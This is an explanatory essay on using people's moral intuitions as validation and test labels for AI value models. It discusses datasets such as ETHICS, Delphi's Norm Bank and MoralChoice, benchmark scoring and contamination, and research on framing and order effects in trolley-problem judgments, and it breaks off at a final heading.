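# Can moral intuitions serve as a validation set for learned AI values?

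## What does it mean to check an AI's values against moral intuitions?

A value model is a learned system that takes a description of an act or situation and returns a moral verdict or rating, such as "wrong" or "permissible". Engineers train it on examples that people have already judged, then test it on new cases by counting how often its verdicts match the ones people accept. Many of those accepted verdicts are moral intuitions, judgments that seem right to a person who has not inferred them from any principle. This procedure comes from ordinary machine learning, where it works well as long as the answers used to score the model are mostly correct. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether moral intuitions meet that condition.

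### Training, validation and test sets

Suppose an email company has 10,000 messages that people have marked "spam" or "not spam". A spam filter learns from 8,000 of them, the training set, by adjusting its internal settings until its answers fit the marks. It could do well on those messages by memorising them, so the engineers hold back the other 2,000. Half of these form the validation set, which is kept out of training and used to choose among models. If the engineers have built twenty filters, they run all twenty on the validation set and keep the one that does best.

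The last 1,000 messages are the test set. The engineers use it once, after they have made all their choices, to estimate how well the chosen filter will do on new mail. They need a separate set because the winning filter's score in the comparison tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose all twenty filters get 95% of mail right in the long run and their mistakes are independent. On 1,000 messages, chance typically moves a score by about 0.7 percentage points either way, so the highest of the twenty scores will tend to be a little above 96%. A related danger is overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to its data that it also fits the errors in the data and predicts new cases worse.

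Researchers split moral data in the same way. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), for instance, reports using about 91,000 examples for training, 11,400 for validation and 11,400 for testing. On a smaller scale, a value model might be tested on 100 described cases that were not used in its training, each with an accepted verdict. If the model is given "a nurse reads a patient's diary while he is asleep" and returns "wrong", and the accepted verdict is also "wrong", the case counts as a match. If the model matches on 87 of the 100 cases, its agreement score, the share of accepted verdicts it reproduces, is 87%.

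If a rival model scored 91%, the engineers would presumably ship it instead. But if four or more of the accepted verdicts are mistaken, the rival may have scored higher by reproducing the mistakes. Because the verdicts serve as a validation set, mistakes in them can affect which model the engineers choose, as well as how good it looks.

### Intuitions, considered judgments and the trolley cases

Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist quoted in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016), describes a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad attached and no awareness of having weighed evidence. A considered judgment is one that a person makes calmly, with the relevant facts and time to reflect, and holds with some confidence. The two categories overlap, because someone can think about a case for a week and still reach a verdict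 without being able to name a principle behind it.

Two imaginary cases are the standard examples. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five.

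Most people nonetheless treat the cases differently. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) presented versions of both cases to visitors to a website. Of those who answered, 89% thought it permissible for a passenger to turn the train and 11% thought it permissible to shove the man. When asked to explain their verdicts, most people could not give a reason that accounted for those verdicts, as one would expect of intuitions.

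The gap between the switch and footbridge cases is consistent, but its size varies. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 people who had chosen to take part online, roughly a third of them young, college-educated men. In every country, more people endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case, and the country averages were 81% and 51%. Professional philosophers were also more likely to endorse it in the switch case. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll, 63% favoured switching and 22% favoured pushing, though many chose neither of the two answers on offer.

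Some of this variation probably arises because Hauser and colleagues asked what was permissible, while Awad and colleagues asked what the man at the scene should do. Still, it is a problem for anyone building a validation set by majority vote, because the footbridge case would be labeled "don't push" based on the first study's numbers and, narrowly, "push" based on the second's average.

### Three things a score might measure

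The same 100 cases could be labeled with what people say when asked, what they would judge on reflection, or what is morally right. An AI's agreement score against one set of labels may be very different from its score against another.

People's moral intuitions can differ from their judgments on reflection. Cushman and Greene (2011), in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, report that in a variant of the footbridge case, people judge it worse to push a man in front of a train than to flip a switch that drops him there. But once people notice that physical force explains the difference, they often decide that force is morally irrelevant. One participant wrote of being "fooled" because the indirect method seemed more passive.

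A value model that rates pushing the man as worse than dropping him matches what people say, while one that rates the two as equally bad matches what many of the same people think after reflection. Which rating is right depends on whether bodily force makes a killing worse, and counting either set of judgments cannot settle that. Reflection may have corrected a mistake, or it may have led people to abandon a sound judgment because they could not explain it. Dropping the man may even be worse, since he gets no chance to struggle, in which case both sets of judgments are wrong.

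Most existing work measures how well a system predicts people's moral judgments. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called Delphi to predict the moral judgments of US crowdworkers, and it matched 92.8% of the held-out labels. They released the labels "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness of those judgements".

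Critics doubt that the task stays so modest. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to an earlier version of Delphi, argues that a system which extracts general ethical principles from individual judgments is a model of what is right, even if its makers describe it differently. The criticism is strongest when people use the output. A survey reports the percentage of respondents who disapproved of an act, whereas a person who types a new situation into Delphi gets an answer such as "it's wrong".

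Predicting people's reflective judgments is different from predicting their first answers. People have conflicting intuitions, and Sotala suggests that an AI system could model how a particular person would reason to resolve them. Scoring such a system would require a record of what people concluded after thinking, which takes much more work to collect than first answers. Sotala also acknowledges that the order in which a person works through several dilemmas might affect her conclusions, so there may be no single reflective verdict to record.

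LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that agreement with the average opinion of some group is at best a proxy for moral rightness. Their main example is the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Matching the answers perfectly would show that a car's choices were popular, but not whether they were ethical.

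Developers may reasonably want any of the three. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes AI that follows people's revealed preferences (what their choices show they want) from AI that follows their ideal preferences or their values. Gabriel also denies that theorists' central task is to find the "true" moral principles. A company that wants a chatbot to avoid shocking its customers needs only the first column, but it would be a mistake to read a score against that column as a score against the last.

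### From Rawls to value learning

The idea of testing a moral theory by how well it fits our judgments about particular cases predates these AI systems. The philosopher John Rawls set out a version in 1951, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He wanted a reasonable method for validating moral rules, and he modeled it on inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports a theory.

Rawls's procedure begins with choosing competent moral judges. They have at least normal intelligence, know the relevant facts, are willing to reconsider their views, allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests as if those interests were their own. Rawls refused to define competence by the conclusions a person reaches. The judges' conclusions were meant to be evidence for moral principles, so choosing judges who already applied those principles would make the argument circular.

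The judgments must also meet seven conditions. The judge faces no penalty for the verdict and stands to gain nothing from it. The case involves an actual conflict of interests. The judge has looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair hearing. He feels certain of the verdict. Competent judges at other times and places have reached the same verdict on similar cases. He did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle. Rawls wrote that "we cannot test a principle honestly" with judgments reached by using that principle. Engineers keep validation examples out of training for much the same reason.

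The philosopher then looks for a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases and reach the same verdicts. Rawls called this an explication, and reproducing the verdicts this way was the first of four tests. Second, the principles should win acceptance after open discussion. Third, they should resolve cases that had been difficult, which Rawls compared to using a scientific theory to predict unknown facts. Fourth, when the principles conflict with a verdict, judges who see the conflict should sometimes decide that the verdict was mistaken.

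That last test differs greatly from a validation set because it can overturn a verdict. A validation set treats the stored verdict as correct, so a model that departs from it loses a point even if the departure would persuade every judge who thought about it. Rawls later developed this idea into the method of reflective equilibrium, which revises principles and verdicts in light of each other until they fit. He also excluded hypothetical cases, a rule that would exclude both trolley cases, because he thought people judge best where they have experience.

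Sotala describes the value learning problem as the challenge of building AI systems that first learn human values and then act in accordance with them. One early proposal was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Other approaches learned directly from moral verdicts. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, discuss a program by Anderson and Anderson that derived a general principle from professional ethicists' intuitions about particular cases. Its justification came from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are "the data of ethics", much as sense-perceptions are the data of a science. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, later tested how well language models predict widespread moral judgments. Cecchini, Pflanzer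 and Dubljević (2024), in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, propose aligning AI with a limited set of reliable intuitions.

Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million moral judgments, belongs to both histories. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on the system, Jiang and colleagues note that Rawls never carried out his procedure and that the technology of 1951 would not have allowed it. They present Delphi as the same idea at scale, but it resembles Rawls's procedure less closely than they suggest. The judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the US, whom nobody had selected for the qualities Rawls listed. Delphi's neural network, with 11 billion parameters, is also not an explication in his sense, because he required principles in ordinary language that an average competent person could understand. Without such principles, judges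 have nothing to discuss or compare with their own verdicts, and the case for the system rests almost entirely on its agreement with the data.

### Why moral labels are harder to check

When a spam filter disagrees with a label, engineers can find out which is wrong by asking the recipient whether she signed up for the mailing or by looking up the sender. LaCroix and Luccioni cite an audit that found an average label error rate of 3.3% across several widely used datasets. Auditors can count these errors because they can look again at a photograph, for example, and see whether its label is right.

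Rechecking a moral verdict mostly means making another moral judgment. An investigator can check the facts behind a verdict, such as whether a lie hurt someone. Once the facts are settled, the engineers can consult more people, or wiser ones, but each will give another moral verdict that is open to the same doubt. Kim and colleagues make this point against relying on experts. Ethicists' intuitions may well conform to valid principles more often than other people's do, but nobody can confirm that without knowing the valid principles independently, and anyone who knew them could apply them without the ethicists.

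Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything beyond moral intuitions to check against. Moral realists think there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. In the PhilPeople poll, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% towards anti-realism. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that a moral benchmark presupposes that such facts exist and that people have access to them. If realism is false, they argue, there is no ground truth to score against.

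This is too hasty, because the alternatives to robust moral realism differ considerably. Constructivists, about a fifth of those who answered a more detailed question in the same poll, hold roughly that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions. On that view, a good record of reflective verdicts could serve as the ground truth. Moral labels would then resemble spam labels, since the recipient's own wishes help determine which mail counts as unwanted. Error theorists, about 5%, think that all moral claims are false, so a score could measure only agreement. For realists, there are independent moral truths that the verdicts could match, but no way to compare the two directly.

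Ross's comparison of moral intuition with perception offers a partial answer. Nobody can check eyesight without relying on the senses, yet people learn which observations to trust by comparing them with one another. Even so, Kim and colleagues point out that "most people judge this wrong" does not entail "this is wrong" without a further moral premise. They reject the obvious candidate, that machines ought to reflect observed human values, because whole societies have condoned slavery. A more defensible premise is that accepted verdicts are right often enough, and their errors random enough, to rank one model above another. Researchers can test this only indirectly, starting with whether people give the same verdict on the same case when nothing morally relevant has changed.

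## How are AI systems scored against moral verdicts?

An agreement score depends on which cases researchers choose, whose verdicts they record and what they count as a match. Researchers have made these choices very differently, so 90% on one set of verdicts may mean something quite different from 90% on another. ETHICS, a dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is a useful first example because they documented nearly every step and other researchers still use it. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, four named after ideas in moral philosophy and one called commonsense morality.

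### Building the ETHICS dataset

Most of the scenarios came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain who had passed a qualification test. For the commonsense part, they wrote one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

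The worker who wrote each short scenario set out to write an obvious case and gave it its first label. Other workers could then confirm the label or have the scenario thrown out. The scenarios therefore show the wrongs that come to mind when a stranger asks for an example, which may differ from the wrongs people struggle with.

About half of the commonsense scenarios are longer and more lifelike. They come from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement, and removed highly political or sexual ones. In one post labeled "clearly in the wrong", an unemployed engineer pretends to have a job and spends every working day in a library. In another, labeled as not clearly wrong, a customer's argument with a phone-shop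 employee turns out to be the final incident that leads the shop to fire the employee.

Workers then relabeled scenarios that other workers had written, and the researchers dropped scenarios with too little agreement. The question and the agreement threshold varied by part. The last column below gives the normal test scores of ALBERT-xxlarge, the language model with the best average in 2020.

| Part | What the model has to judge | Agreement needed to keep an item | Score from guessing | ALBERT-xxlarge |
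|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done something | 4 of 5 workers (short scenarios); 95% of votes (long ones) | 50% | 85.1% |
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers | 6.3% | 59.9% |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers | 6.3% | 64.1% |
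| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits what someone did | 3 of 3 workers | 8.2% | 64.1% |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | A majority of 7 workers | 50% | 81.9% |

Only the commonsense part requires a moral verdict on an act. One item in the utilitarian part compares eating a sour apple with eating a laundry detergent pod. A model can rank those two correctly without judging either act right or wrong, so a high score there is poor evidence that it has learned utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. The justice labels are also weaker than they look, because a reason counts as reasonable if workers could easily imagine an ordinary reasonable person giving it, and even a bad reason can meet that standard.

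### Counting the matches

For commonsense morality, the score is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the moral verdict. For utilitarianism, the model assigns each situation a number, and a pair counts as correct if the more pleasant situation gets the higher number. The other three parts group related items, and the model earns a point only if it gets every item in a group right. With four yes-or-no items in a group, random guessing would earn the point about 6.3% of the time. A model that got 90% of single items right would score about 66%, assuming its errors were independent.

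The early scores were low. ALBERT-xxlarge, after training on thousands of ETHICS examples, averaged 71.0% on the normal test set and 47.9% on a harder one. GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model given at most 32 examples in its prompt, averaged 39.3% and 32.3%. Even a model with a fairly good score could make strange judgments. RoBERTa-large ranked 79.5% of the utilitarian pairs correctly, yet it rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than being in a severe car accident.

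Hendrycks and colleagues built the hard set by repeatedly training two small language models on most of the examples, testing them on the rest, and selecting the examples with the largest errors. The wording of these examples misleads a small model, but they are not necessarily morally difficult, and a person might find them easy.

For most parts of the benchmark, the researchers also used the normal test set to choose among eight combinations of training settings, then reported each model's best result. That makes it a validation set rather than a strict test set, and the scores are perhaps a point or two too high. The inflation hardly matters for models that average 71%, but it would matter a lot if the same method were used to choose between two models at 93% and 94%.

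### Whose judgment a label records

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a far larger collection of 1.7 million judgments by US crowdworkers. They assembled it from four existing datasets, including Social Chemistry, which supplied about 1.5 million judgments, and ETHICS, which supplied 21,000. Much of the collection concerns manners. For example, Delphi labels mowing the lawn late at night as rude and wearing pajamas to a pajama party as expected. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included both manners and morals, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between them.

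On held-out Norm Bank examples, GPT-4 matched 79.5% of the labels, compared with 92.8% for Delphi. Jiang and colleagues take the gap to show that general-purpose language models have a limited moral sense. Much of the gap probably exists because Delphi was trained on how these particular annotators label things. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on just 0.1% of the examples, and GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some labeled examples. A handful of examples can hardly teach a model right from wrong, but it can teach the model whether annotators tend to call a harmless act "good" or "okay". *A Word on Machine Ethics* points out that even a model that fits such data well can only be expected to mimic the population that supplied it.

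*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) introduces MoralChoice, a dataset that separates clear moral cases from disputed ones. Each case describes a situation and offers two actions. For the clear cases, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios in which one action breaks a rule such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios, and three paid annotators judged whether one action was clearly better. 687 scenarios remained, including one in which a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit him. The annotators' majority decided which scenarios stayed, but the rules and GPT-4 had largely determined the answers before any annotator saw them.

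Another 680 cases are ambiguous and have no recorded correct answer, such as one in which a terminally ill mother asks for help to die. For these, Scherrer and colleagues measured how certain each model was and whether the models agreed with one another. They describe their work as a survey of the moral beliefs encoded in language models, which is a more modest aim than grading them. Most of the 28 models preferred the accepted action in the clear cases. The exceptions often involved sports and games. At least seven models strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball, and at least seven would deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck.

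Forum verdicts come from people who chose to read a post and vote on it, and who heard only one side of the story. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used 250 posts and all five of the Reddit forum's verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or readers need more information. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues reduced these to "wrong" and "not wrong" and treated the result as commonsense morality. They counted votes by adding up the upvotes on each comment that gave a verdict. Readers can see earlier comments before they vote, so 95% agreement among 100 votes is weaker evidence than 95% agreement among 100 people who judged the post separately.

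Visitors to the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars, chose between two outcomes of a crash. Its creators presented the totals as evidence about public preferences that could inform rules for such cars. Forcing a choice produces an answer from nearly everyone, including people who would rather have said that both outcomes were equally bad. But the data also show how divided people were. If 55% of visitors would spare the passengers, a researcher can score a car's software on how well it predicts that percentage, instead of treating "spare the passengers" as the correct answer and marking everything else wrong.

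### What happens when disputed cases are dropped

ETHICS sensibly excludes disputed items, since a case without an accepted verdict gives a model nothing to match, but its filter can still let some through. Suppose workers were as divided over the footbridge case as respondents in the 42-country survey, where 51% on average endorsed pushing the man. If five workers judged the case, at least four would endorse pushing about 20% of the time, and at least four would reject it about 18% of the time. The case would therefore pass a four-out-of-five rule more than a third of the time, and its label would depend mostly on which five people took the job. A case that 90% of workers call wrong would pass with that label 92% of the time.

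Most of the remaining cases are therefore easy, but a few are contested and look as settled as the others. Such a set is useful for catching bad models, since we don't need a theory of ethics to know that something is badly wrong with a model that approves of running over pedestrians. But people presumably want advice about hard cases, such as a dying mother, more often than about whether to brake for pedestrians, and success on easy cases is weak evidence of success on hard ones.

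Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 forum posts on which readers had split roughly evenly, then checked whether models were less confident about these than about clear posts. Given one post of each kind, a model that could not tell them apart would be less confident about the disputed one 50% of the time. The three models tested were less confident about the disputed post 56%, 58% and 69% of the time. The lowest figure was for ALBERT-xxlarge, which had the best average score on ETHICS.

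More recent models show a similar pattern. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked several language models which of two patients should receive a kidney, using 14 choices that earlier researchers had put to people. The models mostly agreed with the human majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking habits. They diverged from people when several considerations conflicted, especially where people disagreed among themselves. Across all 14 choices, 17% of human answers went against the more popular option, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers when it was asked repeatedly. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered that option.

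An agreement score on MoralChoice's 687 clear cases would not reveal that certainty, or a leaning that several models share. On the ambiguous cases, Scherrer and colleagues found that GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude often had firm preferences, and that their choices were strongly correlated. For example, all four would refuse to help the dying mother. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences produced this consensus.

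### Where scores stand now

By 2025, the best general-purpose models could reproduce most ETHICS labels without special training. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 matched 92.7% of the labels and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 92.3% when prompted to play a role. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten workers in India relabel each short commonsense scenario in the test set, and the majority verdicts matched 93.9% of the original labels. They suspected that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings. The models thus agree with the labels about as well as a panel from another country did, and some of the remaining mismatches may be errors in the labels.

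Researchers call a benchmark saturated when so many models score well that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets the threshold at about 90%. Saturation is especially a problem for a validation set, because on 1,000 items chance alone will often produce a one-point gap between two equally good models. The 0.4-point gap between Claude and Gemini is therefore no reason to prefer either one.

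*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports ETHICS scores for five reward models, which rate a chatbot's possible answers during training and so come close to being value models in everyday use. They got 93% to 98% of single items right on virtue ethics and 84% to 91% on justice, but only 42% to 56% on utilitarianism, where guessing gets 50%. The low utilitarianism scores came largely from the prompt's wording. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, which is what the labels track, accuracy rose to between 69% and 79%.

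These figures are hard to compare with the 2020 scores because the scoring methods differ. ALBERT-xxlarge's 59.9% on justice is the share of groups in which it answered every item correctly. If its errors were independent, it got about 88% of individual items right, which is within the range of the 2026 reward models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports accuracy only on the scenarios for which a model gives a definite answer. By that rule, a model that declined to judge 20 of 100 cases and matched the verdicts in 76 of the other 80 would score 95% rather than 76%.

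High scores may also partly reflect memorisation if a model's training data include items from the test, a problem *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes as contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search for test questions in a large collection of web text used to train language models. The search found that 28% of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and about a third of ARC, a set of science questions, were contaminated.

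The evidence of contamination is more circumstantial for moral verdicts. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) warns that models are beginning to reach the top of existing moral benchmarks and that contamination could invalidate the results, but it cites earlier work for this and does not measure it. Contamination is plausible because ETHICS has been free to download since 2020. Its longer scenarios are public Reddit posts, so training on web pages could have included both the stories and the readers' verdicts. Training data could also include the 21,000 ETHICS items in the Norm Bank. *The Benchmark Ceiling* adds that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear word for word in training data, so sets that have had their difficult cases removed are at greater risk.

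One way to check for memorisation is to write new cases. Galatolo and colleagues mention a benchmark of new cases on which models performed much worse than on fixed sets. Memorisation would explain the drop, though the new cases may simply have been harder. Other researchers grade the reasons a model gives, as in *MoReBench* (2025), partly because a model and a person can agree on a verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found this with 500 items drawn from ETHICS.

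Even with fresh cases and a sensible counting rule, a model's score depends on what else is in the prompt. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 92.7% to 82.0% when researchers switched to a much longer prompting method built around thought experiments. Shaw and colleagues placed short, morally irrelevant passages before each case, such as a description of a foul smell. In the clear cases from MoralChoice, the unpleasant passages lowered one small model's probability of choosing the accepted action by about 30 percentage points on average. Most of that drop seems to come from adding any text, because the unpleasant passages caused a drop at most 9 points larger than neutral ones did. The researchers took the idea from psychology experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so, although critics have questioned whether those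 experiments are sound.

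## How far do order and wording change people's moral judgments?

Irrelevant features of a questionnaire can change people's moral judgments, just as irrelevant text in a prompt can change a language model's. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording when the relevant facts stay the same. An order effect occurs when a person judges a case differently because of the case she judged before it. Both matter for a validation set because whoever collects the labels must first choose a wording and an order.

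### The disease problem

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under program C, while under program D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

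Programs A and C have the same outcome, because if 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die. B and D are the same gamble. Yet *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) recounts that 72% of the first group favored A, while only 22% of the second group favored C. Most people chose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

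This result may not be about moral judgment. Tversky and Kahneman asked people which program they favored, and someone can favor one program while thinking that either would be permissible. For this reason, Demaree-Cotton (2014) leaves the experiment out of her review in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*. Readers may also interpret the two descriptions differently. If they take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, then A really is better than C.

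In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) tested wording in trolley cases. People agreed more readily with diverting the trolley when the question described it as saving the five rather than killing the one, even though everyone knew that five would live and one would die. The effects of wording and order in their studies were not always large and were sometimes absent.

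The adjective people are given to express a moral judgment also affects their answers. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports an experiment in which people judged 15 short stories using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, so this may not be a framing effect in the strict sense. Still, two datasets could label the same act differently because their questionnaires used different adjectives.

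Even the type of question can change which of two acts people judge morally better. *Moral preference reversals* compares choosing between two acts, rating each of them, and "matching", in which people typically fill in the number that would make two options equally good. One act was killing a person directly and saving many others, and the other was killing a person indirectly and saving only a few. People ranked the direct killing as morally better more often in matching than in choosing or rating. The reversals also appeared when the same people did more than one task.

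### Order effects in trolley cases

Petrinovich and O'Neill also gave people the same dilemmas in opposite orders. In one set, 59 people judged the switch case either before or after two medical dilemmas in which a healthy person dies so that five patients can live. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when the case came first and 1.5 when it came last. Ratings of the medical dilemmas barely changed. Petrinovich and O'Neill had tested for a more complicated interaction and found nothing significant in this set. *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) reanalysed the data and found the difference.

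Later experiments mostly had similar results. Tania Lombrozo reported in 2009 that people judged diverting the trolley in the switch case less permissible if they had read the footbridge case first. In a 2008 study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when the switch case came first, compared with 78% when the footbridge case did. The share who found pushing the man acceptable was about the same in both orders (46% and 48%).

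In 2012, Liao and colleagues tested the loop case, in which the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. The trolley is diverted with a switch, as in the switch case, but the person's body is needed to stop it, as in the footbridge case. Among people who first read the footbridge case, 56% denied that diverting the trolley was permissible, compared with 34% of those who first read the switch case.

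The largest trolley effect comes from an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues. They wrote five versions of the dilemma, with three railway workers in danger instead of five, that moved in small steps from pushing a man off a bridge to flipping a switch. Fifty people rated all five on a scale from 1 to 6, half starting with the push and half with the switch. The average rating for flipping the switch was 4.08 when it came first and 2.68 when it came last. The share who disagreed with flipping it rose from 32% to 68%, so a label set by majority vote would reverse. The average for pushing was 2.16 in both orders.

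These figures are rough because each group had only 25 people. Wiegmann and colleagues had earlier shown the switch version on its own to 20 students, and 15% disagreed with flipping the switch. In the main experiment, 32% of the people who saw that version first disagreed, although they hadn't read another case beforehand either. Much of this 17-point gap is probably chance, and chance may also have enlarged or reduced the 36-point order effect.

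Other trolley effects are smaller. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) cites a 2012 experiment in which reading a footbridge-type case first moved ratings of a switch-type case by half a point on a seven-point scale. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* tested framing in the trolley dilemma with 1,040 participants and reports no significant difference in their choices. Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that the effect they found was so strong because each case closely resembled the one before it, which made it hard to see where the moral difference began.

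Researchers have also found order effects outside trolley cases. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* covers cases such as a man who accidentally hurts his girlfriend. The experiment varied whether people first learned about his intention or her injury, and whether they first judged how wrong the act was or how much punishment he deserved. Both kinds of order affected the answers. This is closer to dataset labeling, because crowdworkers judge nearly every scenario in a batch just after judging another.

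### Why the switch case moves more than the footbridge case

Disapproval seems to carry over from one case to the next more easily than approval does. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, 20 of the people who began with the footbridge case disapproved of pushing the man, and 17 people in that group later disapproved of flipping the switch. In the group that began with the switch case, 17 people approved of flipping the switch, but only six approved of pushing the man at the end. Reading the footbridge case first therefore lowers approval of flipping the switch, but the reverse order has little effect on approval of the push.

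Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Someone who objects to pushing the man may settle on a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person", and then notice that it also forbids flipping the switch. Someone who starts by permitting the switch doesn't need a rule, so she has none to apply to the footbridge case. Lanteri and colleagues instead propose that the thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction that keeps the verdict steady, while the switch case provokes a weaker one that leaves people open to influence.

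The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have a more flattering explanation. They think people see no morally relevant difference between the two cases and so make their verdicts consistent. Rehren and Blunden reply that Campbell and Kumar offer no evidence for this, and that several other explanations are possible. For example, people may carry over their idea of what causes what from the first case to the second.

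If Campbell and Kumar are right, an order effect might be a sign of good reasoning, since the earlier case gives a person something relevant to think about. But people who read the switch case first then read the footbridge case, so both groups have the same two cases to compare. If reasoning about consistency leads one group to condemn both acts and leaves the other approving of one, it hasn't led both groups to the truth. It also doesn't explain the asymmetry, because a person could make her verdicts consistent just as well by approving of the push.

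### The average effect across studies

McDonald and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of framing effects on moral judgments, combining results from 109 articles with 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. They included only experiments that described the same options positively in one version and negatively in the other, such as "lives saved" and "lives lost". The meta-analysis did not cover order effects.

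In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, where d is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. For a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between 60% and 40% saying yes. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, 72% chose an option under one wording and 22% chose the equivalent option under the other. That converts to a d of more than 1, while exact copies of their problem averaged 0.55, so the original result alone overstates the usual effect.

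The size of the effect varied a great deal between experiments. Based on the spread that McDonald and colleagues report, the true effect in most settings would lie between about −0.1 and 1.1, so some wordings probably make no difference and others make a very large one. The average effect hardly depended on whether lives were at stake or whether the participants were students, and it was the same online as in person. Philosophical training may not reduce these effects much, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found framing and order effects among professional philosophers.

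The published average is probably too high. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and many results sat right at the threshold of statistical significance. Both patterns would be expected if journals rejected weak results or researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this bias by adding 93 hypothetical missing results, which reduced the average effect to 0.22, or about 55% against 45%, but did not eliminate it. The method is crude because it assumes that missing studies explain why small studies reported larger effects, when other differences between small and large studies could also explain it.

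A more serious limitation is that most of the evidence concerns one problem. In one of the comparisons, 116 of the 243 effect estimates came from the original disease problem and apparently another 91 came from variants of it, such as those with a different catastrophe or number of lives, for a total of 85%. The disease problem may not even meet McDonald and colleagues' own rules, because it asks which program people favor, and the rules exclude studies that ask people to make a choice without making a moral judgment.

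The other 36 estimates seem to show a weaker effect. Without the exact copies, all the estimates averaged 0.46, while the variants alone averaged 0.53. If every estimate counted equally, the 36 would have to average a little under 0.3, before any correction for publication bias. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that describing outcomes as gains or losses affects people's choices between a safe option and a gamble, but much weaker evidence about verdicts on lying, stealing or breaking promises.

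### How many people change their answers?

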